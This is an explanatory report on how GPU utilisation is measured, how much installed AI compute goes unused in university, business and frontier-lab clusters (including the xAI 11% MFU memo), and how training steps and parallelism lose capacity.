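# How GPU utilisation and access affect the pace and spread of AI progress

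## What AI compute is and why its use might matter

Compute is the computing work that an AI developer has available or uses, measured in arithmetic operations or hours of chip time. It comes from graphics processing units (GPUs) and similar chips. Companies install these by the thousand in data centres to train and run AI models. A single chip can cost tens of thousands of dollars. Even so, the leaders of most major AI companies have said publicly that they want more chips than they can get, according to *What you need to know about AI chips* (2026), an overview by Epoch AI, a research group that measures trends in AI.

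When chips are this scarce, it matters more how much of the installed hardware does useful work and who gets to use it. Some writers on AI infrastructure link both to the pace of AI research and the spread of its results.

### Chips, memory and networks

Engineers first designed GPUs to draw video game graphics. A game builds each picture from millions of small triangles and has to calculate the colour of every pixel 30 to 60 times a second. Most pixels can be calculated independently, so a chip with many small processors can calculate many of them at once.

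Neural networks suit the same kind of hardware. A network stores what it has learned as large tables of numbers, called weights, and training or running it consists mostly of multiplying those tables (matrices) by other tables that represent the input. Each entry in the result is a separate sum, so thousands of processors can compute different entries at the same time. *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues, 2026) explains that this is why GPUs handle AI work more efficiently than CPUs, the general-purpose processors in ordinary computers.

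Nvidia, the largest designer of AI chips, has since shaped its data-centre GPUs around matrix multiplication. Its H100, released in 2022, has 132 processing units, each with four circuits called Tensor Cores that specialise in multiplying matrices. *How to Think About GPUs*, a chapter of the online textbook *How to Scale Your Model*, puts the speed of an H100's Tensor Cores at 990 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, against 66 trillion for its general-purpose cores. A program that cannot use the Tensor Cores is therefore limited to less than a tenth of the chip's peak speed.

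How fast a GPU can work also depends on how quickly data reaches its processor. An H100 holds a model's weights in 80 gigabytes of high-bandwidth memory next to the processor, and about 3.35 trillion bytes a second can travel between the two. Its Tensor Cores can perform 990 trillion operations a second, so the chip must perform roughly 295 operations for each byte it moves to keep them busy.

Large matrix multiplications easily exceed that threshold. Multiplying two square matrices with n rows takes about 2n³ operations. Reading both and writing the result moves 3n² numbers, or 6n² bytes at 16 bits each, so the chip does about n/3 operations per byte. With 4,096 rows that is about 1,365, and memory doesn't slow the chip. With 300 rows it is 100, and about two thirds of the arithmetic capacity is idle, waiting for data. Adding two lists of 32-bit numbers takes only one operation for every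 12 bytes moved, which limits even the slower general-purpose cores to under 1% of their peak speed. The chip is running a program in all of these cases, even when most of its arithmetic capacity is idle.

Over the long run, GPU memory has improved more slowly than arithmetic speed. Del Sozzo and colleagues found that in Nvidia's data-centre GPUs from 2007 to 2025, 16-bit arithmetic speed doubled every 1.43 years, while memory size and bandwidth took more than three years to double. But on the textbook's figures, the newer B200 needs about 281 operations per byte, slightly fewer than the H100.

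Many models don't fit on one chip. A model with 70 billion weights at two bytes each takes 140 gigabytes, more than an H100 can hold, and training needs more memory for intermediate results. So engineers join GPUs into clusters. The basic unit is the node, typically eight GPUs (up to 72 in some newer systems) connected by very fast direct links, which Nvidia calls NVLink. Slower networks, InfiniBand or Ethernet, connect the nodes.

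Each H100 can send about 450 gigabytes a second to the other GPUs in its node, but only about 50 outside it, because the node's GPUs share a total of about 400. GPUs that train a model together have to keep exchanging partial results, and a GPU does no arithmetic while it waits for them. Programmers therefore try to keep the heaviest traffic inside the node.

Other chips also do this job, including Google's tensor processing units (TPUs) and Amazon's Trainium line. *How to Think About TPUs* describes a TPU, like a GPU, as a matrix-multiplying core attached to fast memory. But a TPU has one or two large cores where an H100 has 132 small units, and it links only to its neighbours in a grid. This design is cheaper and more predictable, but it is harder to run new kinds of program on it. People discussing AI infrastructure often use "GPU" to mean all of these chips.

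### Units of compute

Compute is measured in FLOP, or floating-point operations. One FLOP is a single addition or multiplication of numbers that can have a fractional part. Chips often multiply two numbers and add the result to a running total in one step, which by convention counts as two FLOP. FLOP/s is the number of operations per second.

A chip's peak speed is the highest FLOP/s that its design allows. Halving the number of bits used to represent each number roughly doubles this speed. The H100, for example, reaches 990 trillion FLOP/s at 16-bit precision and 1,979 trillion at 8-bit. Manufacturers publish these figures as theoretical maxima, and real programs often fall short of them because of the memory and network constraints described above.

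A GPU-hour is one GPU occupied for one hour. A job that occupies 1,000 GPUs for a day uses 24,000 GPU-hours, which costs $48,000 at $2 per GPU-hour, close to the hourly price of an H100 on a one-year rental in late 2024. GPU-hours measure only how long GPUs are occupied, so an hour spent waiting for data counts the same as an hour of intensive calculation. This is one reason "utilisation" has several meanings, which can give very different numbers for the same cluster.

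To add up fleets of different chips, analysts convert them into H100-equivalents. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users* (2026) divides each chip's peak 8-bit speed by that of the H100 and multiplies by the number of chips. One million of Google's TPUv7 chips count as about 2.3 million H100-equivalents, and one million Trainium2 chips as roughly 660,000. The world's AI computing power had reached around 20 million H100-equivalents by May 2026, and frontier developers used less than half of it, according to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026).

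The H100-equivalent is a convenient but crude unit, because it measures peak arithmetic but not memory or networks. Li (2026), in *Changing how we measure AI chip inference performance*, proposed an index of how well chips run models that includes both. Estimates of growth depend on the measure used. Li found in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (2026) that the world's capacity to run AI agents (models that carry out long tasks in many steps) grew 4.6-fold in a year, while 8-bit compute grew 2.6-fold.

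### Experiments, final training runs and inference

Developers use compute for experiments, final training runs and inference. Experiments are trial runs and other research. For example, a team might train a small model with a new design, or the same model on two mixtures of data, and compare the results. Most of these models never reach users. A final training run produces the model that the company releases. Inference means running a trained model to produce output, such as an answer to a user's question.

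Company accounts don't always separate spending on experiments from spending on final training runs. When two Chinese developers, MiniMax and Z.ai, went public in January 2026, they disclosed in their listing documents what they had spent on compute for research and development. Epoch AI had to compare this with a separate figure for the final runs to work out how much had been spent on everything else. Counting only the compute behind a released model leaves out the failed attempts and small tests that came before it.

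The three uses also make different demands on hardware. A large final run needs thousands of closely connected GPUs for weeks, while an experiment may need one node for an afternoon. Inference has to run when users send requests, so its load rises and falls with the time of day. It also depends more on memory bandwidth, because the chip repeatedly reads the model's weights but does fairly little arithmetic on them for each user.

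### The infrastructure choices

How much a developer gets out of its hardware depends partly on decisions that someone made long before a particular job started.

AI developers can own their hardware or rent it. According to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), OpenAI and Anthropic own very little of the hardware they use and rent the rest from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon and Google. Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to parent companies with enormous fleets, but they can use only the share their parent allots to them. OpenAI reportedly rents mostly under long contracts. If a contract has a fixed fee, an idle hour costs as much as a busy one.

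Developers also choose whether to build one large cluster or several small ones. A single cluster lets a developer spread one training run over more GPUs and finish sooner, if the network is fast enough. Small clusters are good enough for many experiments and much inference, but 200 free GPUs in one building are of little help to a job in another building that needs 200 more.

The choice of chips and software also matters. In December 2026, Amazon's cloud business announced Trainium3SR, a system built for faster inference (Dotson, 2026, *AWS unveils Trainium3SR to bring faster inference*), so a buyer can now match the chip to the use. The model's design matters as well. Google Cloud's *Scale a model on TPUs*, a guide for engineers, warns that a 20% gain on benchmarks is worth nothing if the new design runs 20% less efficiently on the hardware. This rule of thumb is plainly too strict for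 some purposes, but it shows how closely engineers now tie model design to hardware.

Operators face scheduling choices every day. A scheduler is the software that decides which job gets which GPUs and when. Suppose a job needs 512 GPUs and 500 are free. The scheduler can hold the 500 idle until 12 more are free, which delays smaller jobs, or it can start smaller jobs on them, which delays the large one.

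Last, a developer has to divide its compute among experiments, final training runs and inference. Epoch AI estimates that a lab with a million H100-equivalents could do dozens of training runs on the scale of GPT-4 (OpenAI's leading model of 2023) at once. It could instead use the same chips for one much larger run, or to serve customers.

### The argument in four premises

*Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* is one recent statement of the general idea: in *Governing Artificial Intelligence as a Macro Socio-Technical Regime* (2026), infrastructure determines both the technical frontier of AI and the distribution of access to it. *Democratizing AI* (2026) adds efficiency, and treats shared and efficient use of GPUs as necessary for equitable progress. Its measurements compare the speed of CPUs and GPUs, however, so the link from efficient use to fair access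 remains an assertion. Spelled out, the argument has four premises:

1. Much installed compute does no useful work, and operators can recover part of it.
2. Recovering it makes AI cheaper to run.
3. More usable compute makes research faster.
4. Who can obtain compute decides who advances and who benefits.

Usable compute is installed compute multiplied by the share that operators turn into useful work, meaning computation that the answer or product needed, not computation that only kept GPUs busy. If a developer with 1,000 H100s turns 40% of their capacity into useful work, it has 400 H100s' worth of usable compute. Raising the share to 50% adds another 100, as much as buying 250 more GPUs and using them at 40%. This makes better use of existing GPUs attractive at a time when 250 more may be hard to find.

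Better scheduling could eliminate only part of the waste, because it cannot put chips to work without power. As Epoch AI points out, expensive chips sit in warehouses if the electrical grid cannot supply enough electricity.

Each premise can be true while the next is false, though they are easy to mistake for a single claim.

A company might recover wasted GPU-hours, say a tenth of its total, by fixing the crashes on its training cluster. If it spends those hours on more training and answers its users from a different set of machines, the cost of an answer doesn't change. Even a company that does cut the cost of an answer may have no reason to lower its prices, because demand for model output appears to be growing much faster than supply (Sevilla, 2026, *Is a compute crunch coming?*).

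AI can also become cheaper to run without any effect on research. Microsoft runs OpenAI's models on its own machines for its cloud customers. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) notes that a developer may have no operational control over such compute and so cannot move it to research. OpenAI has also not received a share of the revenue from this business since the two companies renegotiated their agreement in April 2026. If Microsoft found a way to serve these models with half the GPUs, it would save money and its customers might too, but OpenAI's researchers would get no additional chips.

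Even if extra compute makes research faster, the benefits can reach people who have very little of it, because some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. In the first five months of 2026, the best of these open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones, according to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026). A small firm that could never afford the training run can rent a few GPUs and use the resulting model. This weakens the claim that compute decides who benefits from AI more than the claim that it decides who advances it. *Who Gets to Do Computing Research?* (2026) reports that industry produced nearly 90% of notable AI models in 2024 and that Epoch AI identified none from academia. Those figures fit the idea that compute decides who works at the frontier, though universities also differ from companies in salaries, data and engineering staff.

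Access to GPUs can matter even when no GPU time is wasted. The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to some countries, and better scheduling in American data centres would not change which chips buyers in those countries are allowed to import. Del Sozzo and colleagues estimate that the rules had left a 23.6-fold performance gap between controlled and uncontrolled chips, and that recent policy changes could shrink it to 3.54-fold.

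## What GPU utilisation measures and how much capacity is lost

Whether installed compute does useful work depends on what counts as use. A job can hold a GPU without running anything on it, run a program that leaves most of the chip idle, or calculate at full speed towards a result that nobody needs. Each can count as full utilisation by one measure and waste by another, so testing the first premise requires knowing which measure a percentage comes from.

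### Allocation rate

The simplest measure is the allocation rate, the share of available GPU-hours that a scheduler has assigned to jobs. It is very easy to collect because the scheduler already records its assignments.

The utilisation rate depends on which hours count as available. *Utilization*, a University of Chicago dashboard for one of its clusters, shows that in the year to date jobs held 77.7% of the GPU-hours when the hardware was working, but 73.5% of all installed GPU-hours. Breakdowns and maintenance account for the difference.

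A researcher who reserves eight GPUs on Friday and leaves a frozen script on them until Monday raises the allocation rate as much as one who uses them to train a model all weekend. The university warns on the dashboard that the scheduler records each assignment but not whether the GPU was busy.

A large improvement can also leave the allocation rate unchanged. *Impactful scheduling for GPU clusters*, a post by the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), calls this rate occupancy. About 150 researchers at the institute share thousands of GPUs and ask for two to three times as much GPU time as is available. Occupancy was 98% both before and after the institute replaced its scheduler, according to PyTorchKR's *Ai2의 GPU 인프라 개선 사례* (2026), a Korean summary of the post. But before the change, one debugging job in ten waited at least two hours to start, and afterwards one in ten waited at least 30 seconds.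 That difference matters a great deal to someone testing a one-line fix.

### Device activity

Device activity is the share of a GPU's processing units that are busy over time, as measured by the GPU's own counters. Most people check it with nvidia-smi, Nvidia's monitoring program, but the standard nvidia-smi figure is only the share of time in which the GPU was running any program, however little of the chip that program used.

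Sheinberg, Gupta and Li (2026), in *Plenty of Room in the Middle*, tested this on the A100, the predecessor of the H100. The A100 has 108 processing units. They wrote a program that only loops for 20 seconds and ran it on different numbers of units. With one unit running, nvidia-smi can show 100% when less than 1% of the units are in use.

Nvidia's monitoring software for data centres has a better counter, which averages activity over all the units. But a unit still counts as busy while it waits for data from memory, so a program slowed by memory access can keep every unit busy by this measure while doing very little arithmetic.

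### Model FLOPs utilisation

Model FLOPs utilisation (MFU) avoids this problem by ignoring the counters. It starts from the FLOPs per second that the model's mathematics requires and divides them by the hardware's peak. For training a language model, the usual formula is:

MFU = 6 × parameters × tokens per second / (number of GPUs × peak FLOP/s)

The parameters are the model's weights, and tokens are the words and pieces of words it reads. The 6 is roughly the number of FLOP that training takes per weight for each token. The forward pass, in which the model makes a prediction from the text, takes about one multiplication and one addition, or 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which calculates how each weight should change, takes about twice as many, or 4 FLOP.

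For example, a model with 70 billion parameters might train on 1,000 H100s and process 942,000 tokens a second. Its calculations require 6 × 70 billion × 942,000 FLOP every second, or about 396 quadrillion. Each GPU can in theory do 989 trillion FLOP a second, so all 1,000 could do 989 quadrillion. The model FLOP utilisation (MFU) is therefore 396/989, or 40%.

Some engineers report hardware FLOPs utilisation (HFU) instead, which counts every operation the chips perform, including repeats. The main source of repeats is recomputation: to save memory, engineers often discard the intermediate results of the forward pass and calculate them again when the backward pass needs them. If they recompute everything, each weight costs 8 FLOP per token, so the run above has an HFU of 53% at the same training speed.

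MFU and HFU can move in opposite directions. If the engineers free enough memory to stop recomputing, and the run speeds up to 1.1 million tokens a second, the model trains 17% faster and MFU rises from 40% to 47%, but HFU falls from 53% to 47%. MFU is the better measure of how much training a cluster gets done.

Model FLOP/s utilisation (MFU) still depends on choices that are rarely stated alongside the headline figure, such as which of the chip's peak speeds to divide by. If a run on H100s does 500 trillion model FLOP/s per chip in 8-bit arithmetic, its MFU is 25% against the 8-bit peak and 51% against the 16-bit peak.

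The formula also leaves out attention, the step in which a model relates each token to the others. Attention takes more arithmetic as the text gets longer. In a 70-billion-parameter model of a common design (80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide), it adds about 8% to the total arithmetic for passages of 8,192 tokens. For passages of 131,072 tokens, it more than doubles the total, so the formula greatly understates MFU.

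MFU is most misleading for inference, where memory bandwidth often sets the limit. To produce one token for one user, a GPU does only about two operations with each weight it reads. An H100 reads at most 3.35 trillion bytes a second, so at two bytes a weight it can do at most 3.35 trillion FLOP/s, an MFU of 0.3% even with its memory bandwidth fully used. If it serves 64 users each time it reads the weights, the maximum is still only about 22%. A low MFU during inference may therefore reflect the workload more than any mistake by the operator.

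### Goodput and useful work

MFU usually measures a run's efficiency while it is in progress. Goodput is the share of a cluster's potential output that becomes lasting progress, after subtracting waiting, failures and repeated work. Suppose a training job on 1,000 GPUs crashes three hours after it last saved its state. The job has to restart from the saved copy, so 3,000 GPU-hours of work are lost. MFU may have been an excellent 40% during those three hours, but the lost work adds nothing to goodput.

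A job can have high goodput and still be unnecessary. If two teams in a company unknowingly train the same model and neither run crashes, both runs have high goodput.

GPU counters cannot detect whether work is useful, because that depends on whether the answer or product needed it. *ComputeWise* (Pakhomov, Pakhomova and colleagues, 2026) describes an AI agent that kept its simulated GPUs busy 93% of the time, largely on training runs that its question did not require. The researchers could tell that these runs were unnecessary because they had written the question and a rule for settling it.

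Real research seldom comes with such a rule, so judgements about which work was useful can mislead too. A trial run that rules out a bad design is useful, even though the finished model uses nothing from it. Researchers often can't tell whether the eighth such trial was necessary until it has finished. A manager who counted only the runs behind a successful product as useful would classify most research as waste.

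### How the losses multiply

Each stage of loss applies to what the previous stage left over, so the remaining percentages multiply. If a cluster's scheduler assigns 90% of the hours to jobs, 90% of those hours may be productive, with the rest going to starting up, crashing and repeating lost work. If the jobs' MFU is 40% during the productive hours, the cluster delivers 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.4 = 32.4% of its peak.

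If engineers raise the MFU to 50%, usable compute rises to 40.5% of peak. That is 1.25 times as much as before with no new chips, provided that the same share of the work is useful.

Raising both scheduling and reliability from 90% to 100% would achieve slightly less, bringing the cluster to 40% of peak, or 1.23 times its current output. On a cluster like this, making the training program faster raises output more than filling every empty hour and preventing every crash. The opposite is true where many GPUs have no jobs. If the scheduler assigned only half the hours, filling the rest would double the output.

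Goodput figures differ in how many of these factors they include. ML Productivity Goodput, a version that Pakhomov and colleagues cite, separates scheduling, runtime and program efficiency, which roughly correspond to the three factors here. This cluster's goodput would be 81% if an operator counted only the first two factors and 32.4% if they counted all three.

### A university cluster with long queues and idle chips

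Sheinberg and colleagues studied a Princeton University research cluster of 319 A100 GPUs. They installed their own monitoring tool, which read the GPUs' counters ten times a second, and analysed ten days of data from fall 2024. In that time, 150 people from 12 departments submitted 7,399 jobs.

On average, 29% of the GPUs' processing units were active, and jobs used 16% of the GPUs' memory. Yet the median single-GPU job waited in the queue for almost two hours, and the median multi-GPU job waited two days.

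Jobs can queue while chips sit idle because each job gets a whole GPU, however little of it the job uses. Half of the jobs kept less than 5% of their processing units active on average. The scheduler relies on users' estimates of how long their jobs will take, but only about a fifth of those estimates were within a factor of two of the actual running time, so it schedules jobs poorly. A job that needs several GPUs also has to wait until enough are free at once.

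This is a careful measurement of a cluster whose mix of work is almost the opposite of that at a company that trains large language models. Chemistry, together with chemical and biological engineering, took 61% of the reserved GPU time, and computer science took 5%. About 95% of the jobs used a single GPU, and only seven jobs in the ten days ran on more than one node.

The 29% is an average over the whole cluster, so it includes any GPU that no job held at the time. Completely idle jobs held less than 3% of the reserved GPU time, so most of the unused capacity was in jobs that were doing some work.

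### Allocation and activity in the same experiment

The gap between having a GPU and using it is easiest to see in studies that measured both at once. *Athanor* (Zhou, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gave four AI agents 32 GPUs and 104 hours to improve a small language model. The agents chose the experiments, and the researchers' software ran them.

Jobs held 3,086 of the 3,315 available GPU-hours, or 93%. The GPUs' own readings show that they were computing for about 75% of the available hours. If those readings came from nvidia-smi's standard figure, the share of processing units in use was lower still.

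The two figures differ by roughly 600 GPU-hours, and Zhou and colleagues traced around 40% of that gap to two causes. In one kind of training, the model writes a batch of answers and the software waits for the longest answer before continuing, which left GPUs below 10% utilisation for 155 GPU-hours. Starting up jobs and evaluations took about another 90 GPU-hours.

GPUs sat idle waiting for an agent to decide what to do for less than 1% of the GPU-hours. The software may explain much of this, because it let an agent start several experiments without waiting for the first to finish. The figure also comes from a single campaign on 32 GPUs with a four-billion-parameter model, so it is weak evidence about clusters with thousands of GPUs.

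### Business clusters

Cast AI, a company that sells software for reducing cloud costs, reports an average GPU utilisation of 5%. According to TechRadar's *'5% utilization is a math fail'*, the company directly measured tens of thousands of clusters on the three largest American clouds before applying any of its optimisations. The clusters ran Kubernetes, which businesses use to manage all kinds of applications across many servers.

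Cast AI has an interest in finding waste that its product removes. Its measurement may still be right, but TechRadar gives few of the details needed to judge it. The article does not say how many of the clusters contained GPUs, what the GPUs were used for or which counter Cast AI read. If many of the GPUs served models to a few users at a time, we would expect low readings on some measures. The article also mentions one organisation that reached 49% on its H200s and 30% on its H100s, so utilisation varies widely around the average.

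The headline of *Why 95% of enterprise GPUs sit idle* (Sherman, 2026) wrongly restates low average utilisation as a count of idle GPUs. An average of 5% could mean that one GPU in twenty runs at full capacity while the others do nothing, or that every GPU runs at 5%, in which case none is free to lend to anyone else.

A survey provides weaker evidence for the same conclusion. VentureBeat, a technology publication, questioned 385 people at organisations with at least 100 employees between July and September 2026. *意外！79%企业GPU利用率竟不足一半* (2026), an article by the Chinese technology outlet 机器之心, reports that 79% said their GPUs were idle at least half the time. The monthly results stayed between 77% and 81%. The answers are respondents' impressions of their own companies or, for some consultants, of a client's.

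Other figures are not based on measurements. *The Missing Adapter Layer for Research Computing* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2026) states that average utilisation is typically below 30% where each academic has a separate machine, but offers this as an expectation. Princeton's figure of 29% does not confirm it, because Princeton's users share their GPUs through a scheduler.

### The xAI memo

Much less evidence is available about the largest AI developers. The best-known figure concerns xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, which SpaceX acquired in February 2026. That spring Michael Nicolls, a SpaceX executive who had become xAI's president, told staff in a memo that the training performance of the company's compute was "embarrassingly low". The company planned to improve it significantly within two months. Business Insider's *XAI reorganizes its engineering team ahead of SpaceX IPO* first reported the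 memo but gives no utilisation figure.

The Information, a technology news outlet, reported that xAI had around 500,000 Nvidia GPUs and that its MFU had been about 11% "in recent weeks", citing a person who had seen the data in an internal memo. A researcher at a rival company called this appallingly low, but added that most of xAI's competitors struggled to get past 40%.

Neither outlet says whether the 11% describes individual training runs or the whole fleet, and the difference is large. Engineers normally calculate MFU for a single run, and Nicolls's phrase about training performance fits that reading. But The Information introduces the figure by explaining that training comes in bursts, with quiet periods while researchers study their results. Those quiet periods lower the fleet's average but not the MFU of each run.

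If 11% is the MFU of xAI's training runs, its training software achieved little more than a quarter of the MFU that rivals find hard to exceed. If 11% is an average over the whole fleet, the runs themselves might have been fine, because a company whose runs reach 40% also averages 11% when its GPUs spend only 27.5% of their hours on productive training. A company with the first problem needs better training software, while one with the second needs more jobs or fewer GPUs.

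*SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic* (Constantin, 2026) provides some independent evidence of engineering trouble. It reports that SpaceX rented xAI's Colossus 1 data centre to Anthropic after communication delays and mismatched chips hampered efforts to connect it to other sites. This does not settle which average the memo used.

Mujtaba, in *xAI Is Reportedly Using Just 11% of Its 550,000 NVIDIA GPUs*, mistakenly treats xAI's 11% MFU as the share of GPUs in use, equivalent to about 60,000 chips. That many GPUs could do the same work only at their theoretical peak, which nobody reaches. A fairer comparison is with a competitor at 40% MFU, which would need about 140,000 GPUs to do the training work of xAI's 500,000, assuming that both companies measure MFU in the same way. The article also gives 43% for Meta and 46% for Google without citing a source or specifying whether those figures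 cover individual training runs or whole fleets.

### Why the figures do not form a ranking

Put side by side, the published percentages look like a league table. They have different numerators and different denominators.

| Source | Figure | What it counts | Out of what |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Chicago | 77.7% | GPU-hours assigned to jobs | Hours when the hardware worked |
| Zhou and colleagues | 93% | GPU-hours held by jobs | Available hours on 32 GPUs |
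| Zhou and colleagues | about 75% | Computing time, as the GPUs report it | The same hours |
| Sheinberg and colleagues | 29% | Active processing units | All units in the cluster over ten days |
| The Information | about 11% | Arithmetic that the models required | Peak speed, for runs or for the fleet |
| TechRadar | 5% | GPU utilisation, counter unstated | GPUs in business clusters |

The operator of the example cluster above could truthfully publish 90%, 81%, 40% or 32.4%, depending on the measure, and the cluster's position in the table would change accordingly. The table therefore doesn't show that Princeton's chemists use their GPUs better than xAI's engineers.

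Activity sets an upper limit on the share of peak performance a cluster can deliver, because an inactive processing unit does no arithmetic. Princeton's cluster, at 29% activity, can therefore deliver at most 29% of its peak, and in practice it delivers less because active units also wait for data. xAI's 11% is a share of peak, and Princeton's equivalent figure could be above or below that.

Even when two operators use the same measure, their workloads may differ. A chemistry simulation, a chatbot and a large training run load a chip in different ways, and careful accounting cannot make their utilisation percentages comparable. The most informative comparisons are between two periods on one cluster, with the same jobs and measure.

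### Why 100% is a poor target

Memory and network limits keep real programs below a GPU's peak speed, as does any calculation other than matrix multiplication. If most leading developers struggle to exceed 40% of that peak, most of the other 60% is unavailable to them in the short term. Engineers can reduce some of these technical causes more than others.

Trying to fill every hour also has a drawback, because waiting times climb steeply as utilisation approaches 100%. In the simplest mathematical model of a queue, jobs arrive at random, vary randomly in length and run on one machine. The average wait is then u/(1 − u) times the average job length, where u is the share of time that the machine is busy. A job waits for an average of one job length at 50% utilisation, nine at 90% and 49 at 98%.

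A cluster with many GPUs does better than this, since a job can take whichever GPU comes free first. Schedulers can also let urgent jobs take turns with long ones, which is how Ai2 combined 98% occupancy with short waits for debugging. PyTorchKR notes that large jobs can still wait a long time on such clusters because the free GPUs are scattered. A researcher waiting for a GPU may cost more than an idle GPU, which costs a few dollars an hour.

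Companies that serve users also need spare capacity, in their case to handle peak demand. Suppose a service needs 20 GPUs in its busiest hour each day and four on average. With 20 GPUs its average utilisation is 20%, but if the company gave up 16 of them it would turn customers away every day. TechRadar reports that companies pay for about 20 times the GPU capacity their workloads use at any given moment. That is equivalent to 5% utilisation, and it does not mean they could manage with a twentieth of the hardware.

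Speed can be worth some inefficiency too. Suppose a training run takes 20 days on 1,000 GPUs at an MFU of 40%. On 2,000 GPUs, with more time lost to communication, MFU might drop to 35%. The run would then finish in about 11.5 days but use 14% more GPU-hours. A company racing to release a model could reasonably prefer that, despite the lower utilisation.

### How people can game a utilisation target

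Once managers reward or punish staff for GPU utilisation, staff can raise the percentage without getting more done. By November 2026, Musk had warned SpaceX engineers that wasting GPUs was a firing offence, according to *SpaceX earns billions renting AI compute to Anthropic and Google* (Udinmwen, 2026).

The allocation rate is the easiest target to meet, since a team only has to hold on to its GPUs between experiments. The looping program from Sheinberg and colleagues' test would meet a target based on nvidia-smi while producing nothing. MFU is harder to inflate, but a team can quote its best stretch of a run, or divide by the lower 16-bit peak when the run uses 8-bit numbers. It can also choose a model design that keeps the chips busy instead of one that learns more from each operation. Goodput depends on which delays the operator counts.

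There is only thin evidence for a story, repeated on several websites, that xAI staff reran finished jobs to raise their utilisation figures. *xAI GPU Cluster Utilization Remains Low at 11%* (2026), a short summary that credits The Information, states that "some teams reportedly rerun completed tests" to report better usage. The sentence follows several about xAI but does not say whose teams they were. Machine Heart's *Musk's 550K Nvidia GPUs Achieve Only 11% Utilization* also draws on The Information, but attributes the practice to many AI labs, which it says run redundant jobs to protect their allocations. Business Insider's account of the memo does not mention the practice.

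There is a second-hand report that the practice exists in the industry, but no firm evidence ties it to xAI. The motive Machine Heart describes is believable. If a company takes GPUs away from teams that leave them idle, a team that will need its GPUs next week has a reason to keep them running this week. Repeating jobs for this purpose raises allocation and device activity. It also raises a fleet's average MFU, because the chips are doing a model's arithmetic, so only a measure of useful work would expose the practice.

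### How much operators could recover

The measurements support the claim that much of the installed compute in the clusters they cover does no useful work. At Princeton, most processing units were inactive while people queued for days, and the gap between theoretical and achievable performance doesn't explain that. The survey and Cast AI's figure suggest that many businesses have a similar problem, but both are described too vaguely to show how large it is.

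These studies mostly measured idle capacity without trying to fill it, so it is harder to establish how much could be recovered. At Princeton, cancelling every completely idle job would have freed less than 3% of the reserved GPU time. Recovering more would require running several jobs on one GPU. Sheinberg and colleagues argue that there is room for this, since more than 70% of jobs used less than a fifth of the GPU's memory. But jobs that share a GPU can slow each other down, so it is unclear how much faster the queue would move.

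How much the leading AI developers could gain depends heavily on their current utilisation. A lab whose training runs are at 40% might increase its output by a quarter by reaching 50%, which Mujtaba gives as xAI's target. A lab at 11% could more than triple its output by catching up with its rivals. But the evidence for these labs consists of one leaked number and one competitor's remark, and neither covers inference, which occupies a large part of their hardware.

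No source combines such figures into an estimate for the world's roughly 20 million H100-equivalents, and averaging the percentages above would not produce one. The first premise is safest as a claim about particular clusters. Many could do noticeably more with the chips they have, often tens of per cent more and in bad cases at least twice as much. None of these measurements supports the twentyfold gain that a 5% average seems to imply.

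## How training clusters lose compute and how they recover it

Two labs with the same chips can train models at very different shares of the chips' peak speed. Part of the difference comes from delays in every training step, and part from crashes that stop the run. Both tend to get worse as clusters grow.

### One training step

A training run repeats a short procedure, called a step, many thousands of times. The GPUs load a batch of text and run the forward pass, then the backward pass. The backward pass gives every weight a gradient, a number that shows how changing the weight would affect the model's errors. The GPUs then combine their gradients, adjust the weights and begin the next step. Salpekar, Varma and colleagues report in *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (2026) that a step took about 20 seconds in a Meta test on 98,000 H100s.

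GPUs can lose time at any point in this procedure. They wait for the batch if storage delivers the text too slowly. Between the large matrix multiplications, they run many small operations that memory bandwidth slows down. Each program that a GPU runs, called a kernel, also takes a moment to start.

These fixed overheads matter most for small models. *Neurograf v1* (2026), which describes a family of Romanian language models, reports that four H100s trained a 160-million-parameter model at 664,000 tokens a second and a 6-billion-parameter model at 45,000. By the six-FLOP formula, the small model used about 16% of the GPUs' peak throughput and the large one about 41%.

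GPUs that train one model also have to wait for each other. *SCOUT* (2026), a paper on locating faults in training clusters, points out that a step can go no faster than its slowest participant. If 999 machines finish their share in 10 seconds and one takes 13, the step takes 13 seconds and the other 999 are idle for 23% of it.

### Dividing a model among GPUs

How much the GPUs wait depends on how engineers divide the work. Large runs usually combine several of these methods:

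- **Data parallelism** gives each group of GPUs a complete copy of the model, called a replica, and different text to read. The replicas exchange gradients at every step.
- **Tensor parallelism** splits individual matrices across GPUs. The GPUs must exchange partial results many times within a step, so engineers usually keep this traffic inside a node.
- **Pipeline parallelism** gives each group of GPUs some of the model's layers. The groups, called stages, pass on only their results, but a stage has nothing to do until the previous one has produced something.
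- **Expert parallelism** suits mixture-of-experts models, in which each token passes through only a few of many subnetworks, called experts. Different GPUs hold different experts, so tokens have to travel between GPUs, and a popular expert can keep the others waiting.

The waiting in a pipeline is easy to calculate. Engineers cut each batch into micro-batches so that the second stage can start on one while the first stage works on the next. Suppose there are p stages and m micro-batches, and every stage needs one unit of time per micro-batch. The last micro-batch leaves the pipeline after m + p − 1 units, and each stage has worked for m of them, so

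idle share = (p − 1) / (m + p − 1).

With 8 stages and 32 micro-batches, the batch takes 39 units and each stage is idle for 7 of them, or 18%. With 128 micro-batches, the idle share falls to 5%. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, puts the loss at 15–25% for a four-stage pipeline, which corresponds to 9 to 17 micro-batches under this formula.

Engineers can also change the order of work. In *Efficient Large-Scale Language Model Training on GPU Clusters Using Megatron-LM* (2021), Narayanan, Shoeybi and colleagues gave each GPU several small blocks of layers from different parts of the model instead of one large block. Each block takes less time, so the pipeline fills and empties sooner. This raised training speed by more than 10%.

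### Why larger clusters lose more

Adding GPUs shortens the arithmetic in a training step but not the exchange of gradients. For example, a model with 70 billion parameters might train on 1,024 H100s, with each replica split across the eight GPUs of a node. For a batch of 4 million tokens, the arithmetic takes about 2.8 seconds at 60% of peak speed. Each GPU holds 17.5 gigabytes of gradients and must send about twice that amount to combine them with those from other replicas. At 50 gigabytes a second, this takes 0.7 seconds. If the GPUs do no arithmetic during that time, they lose 20% of the step.

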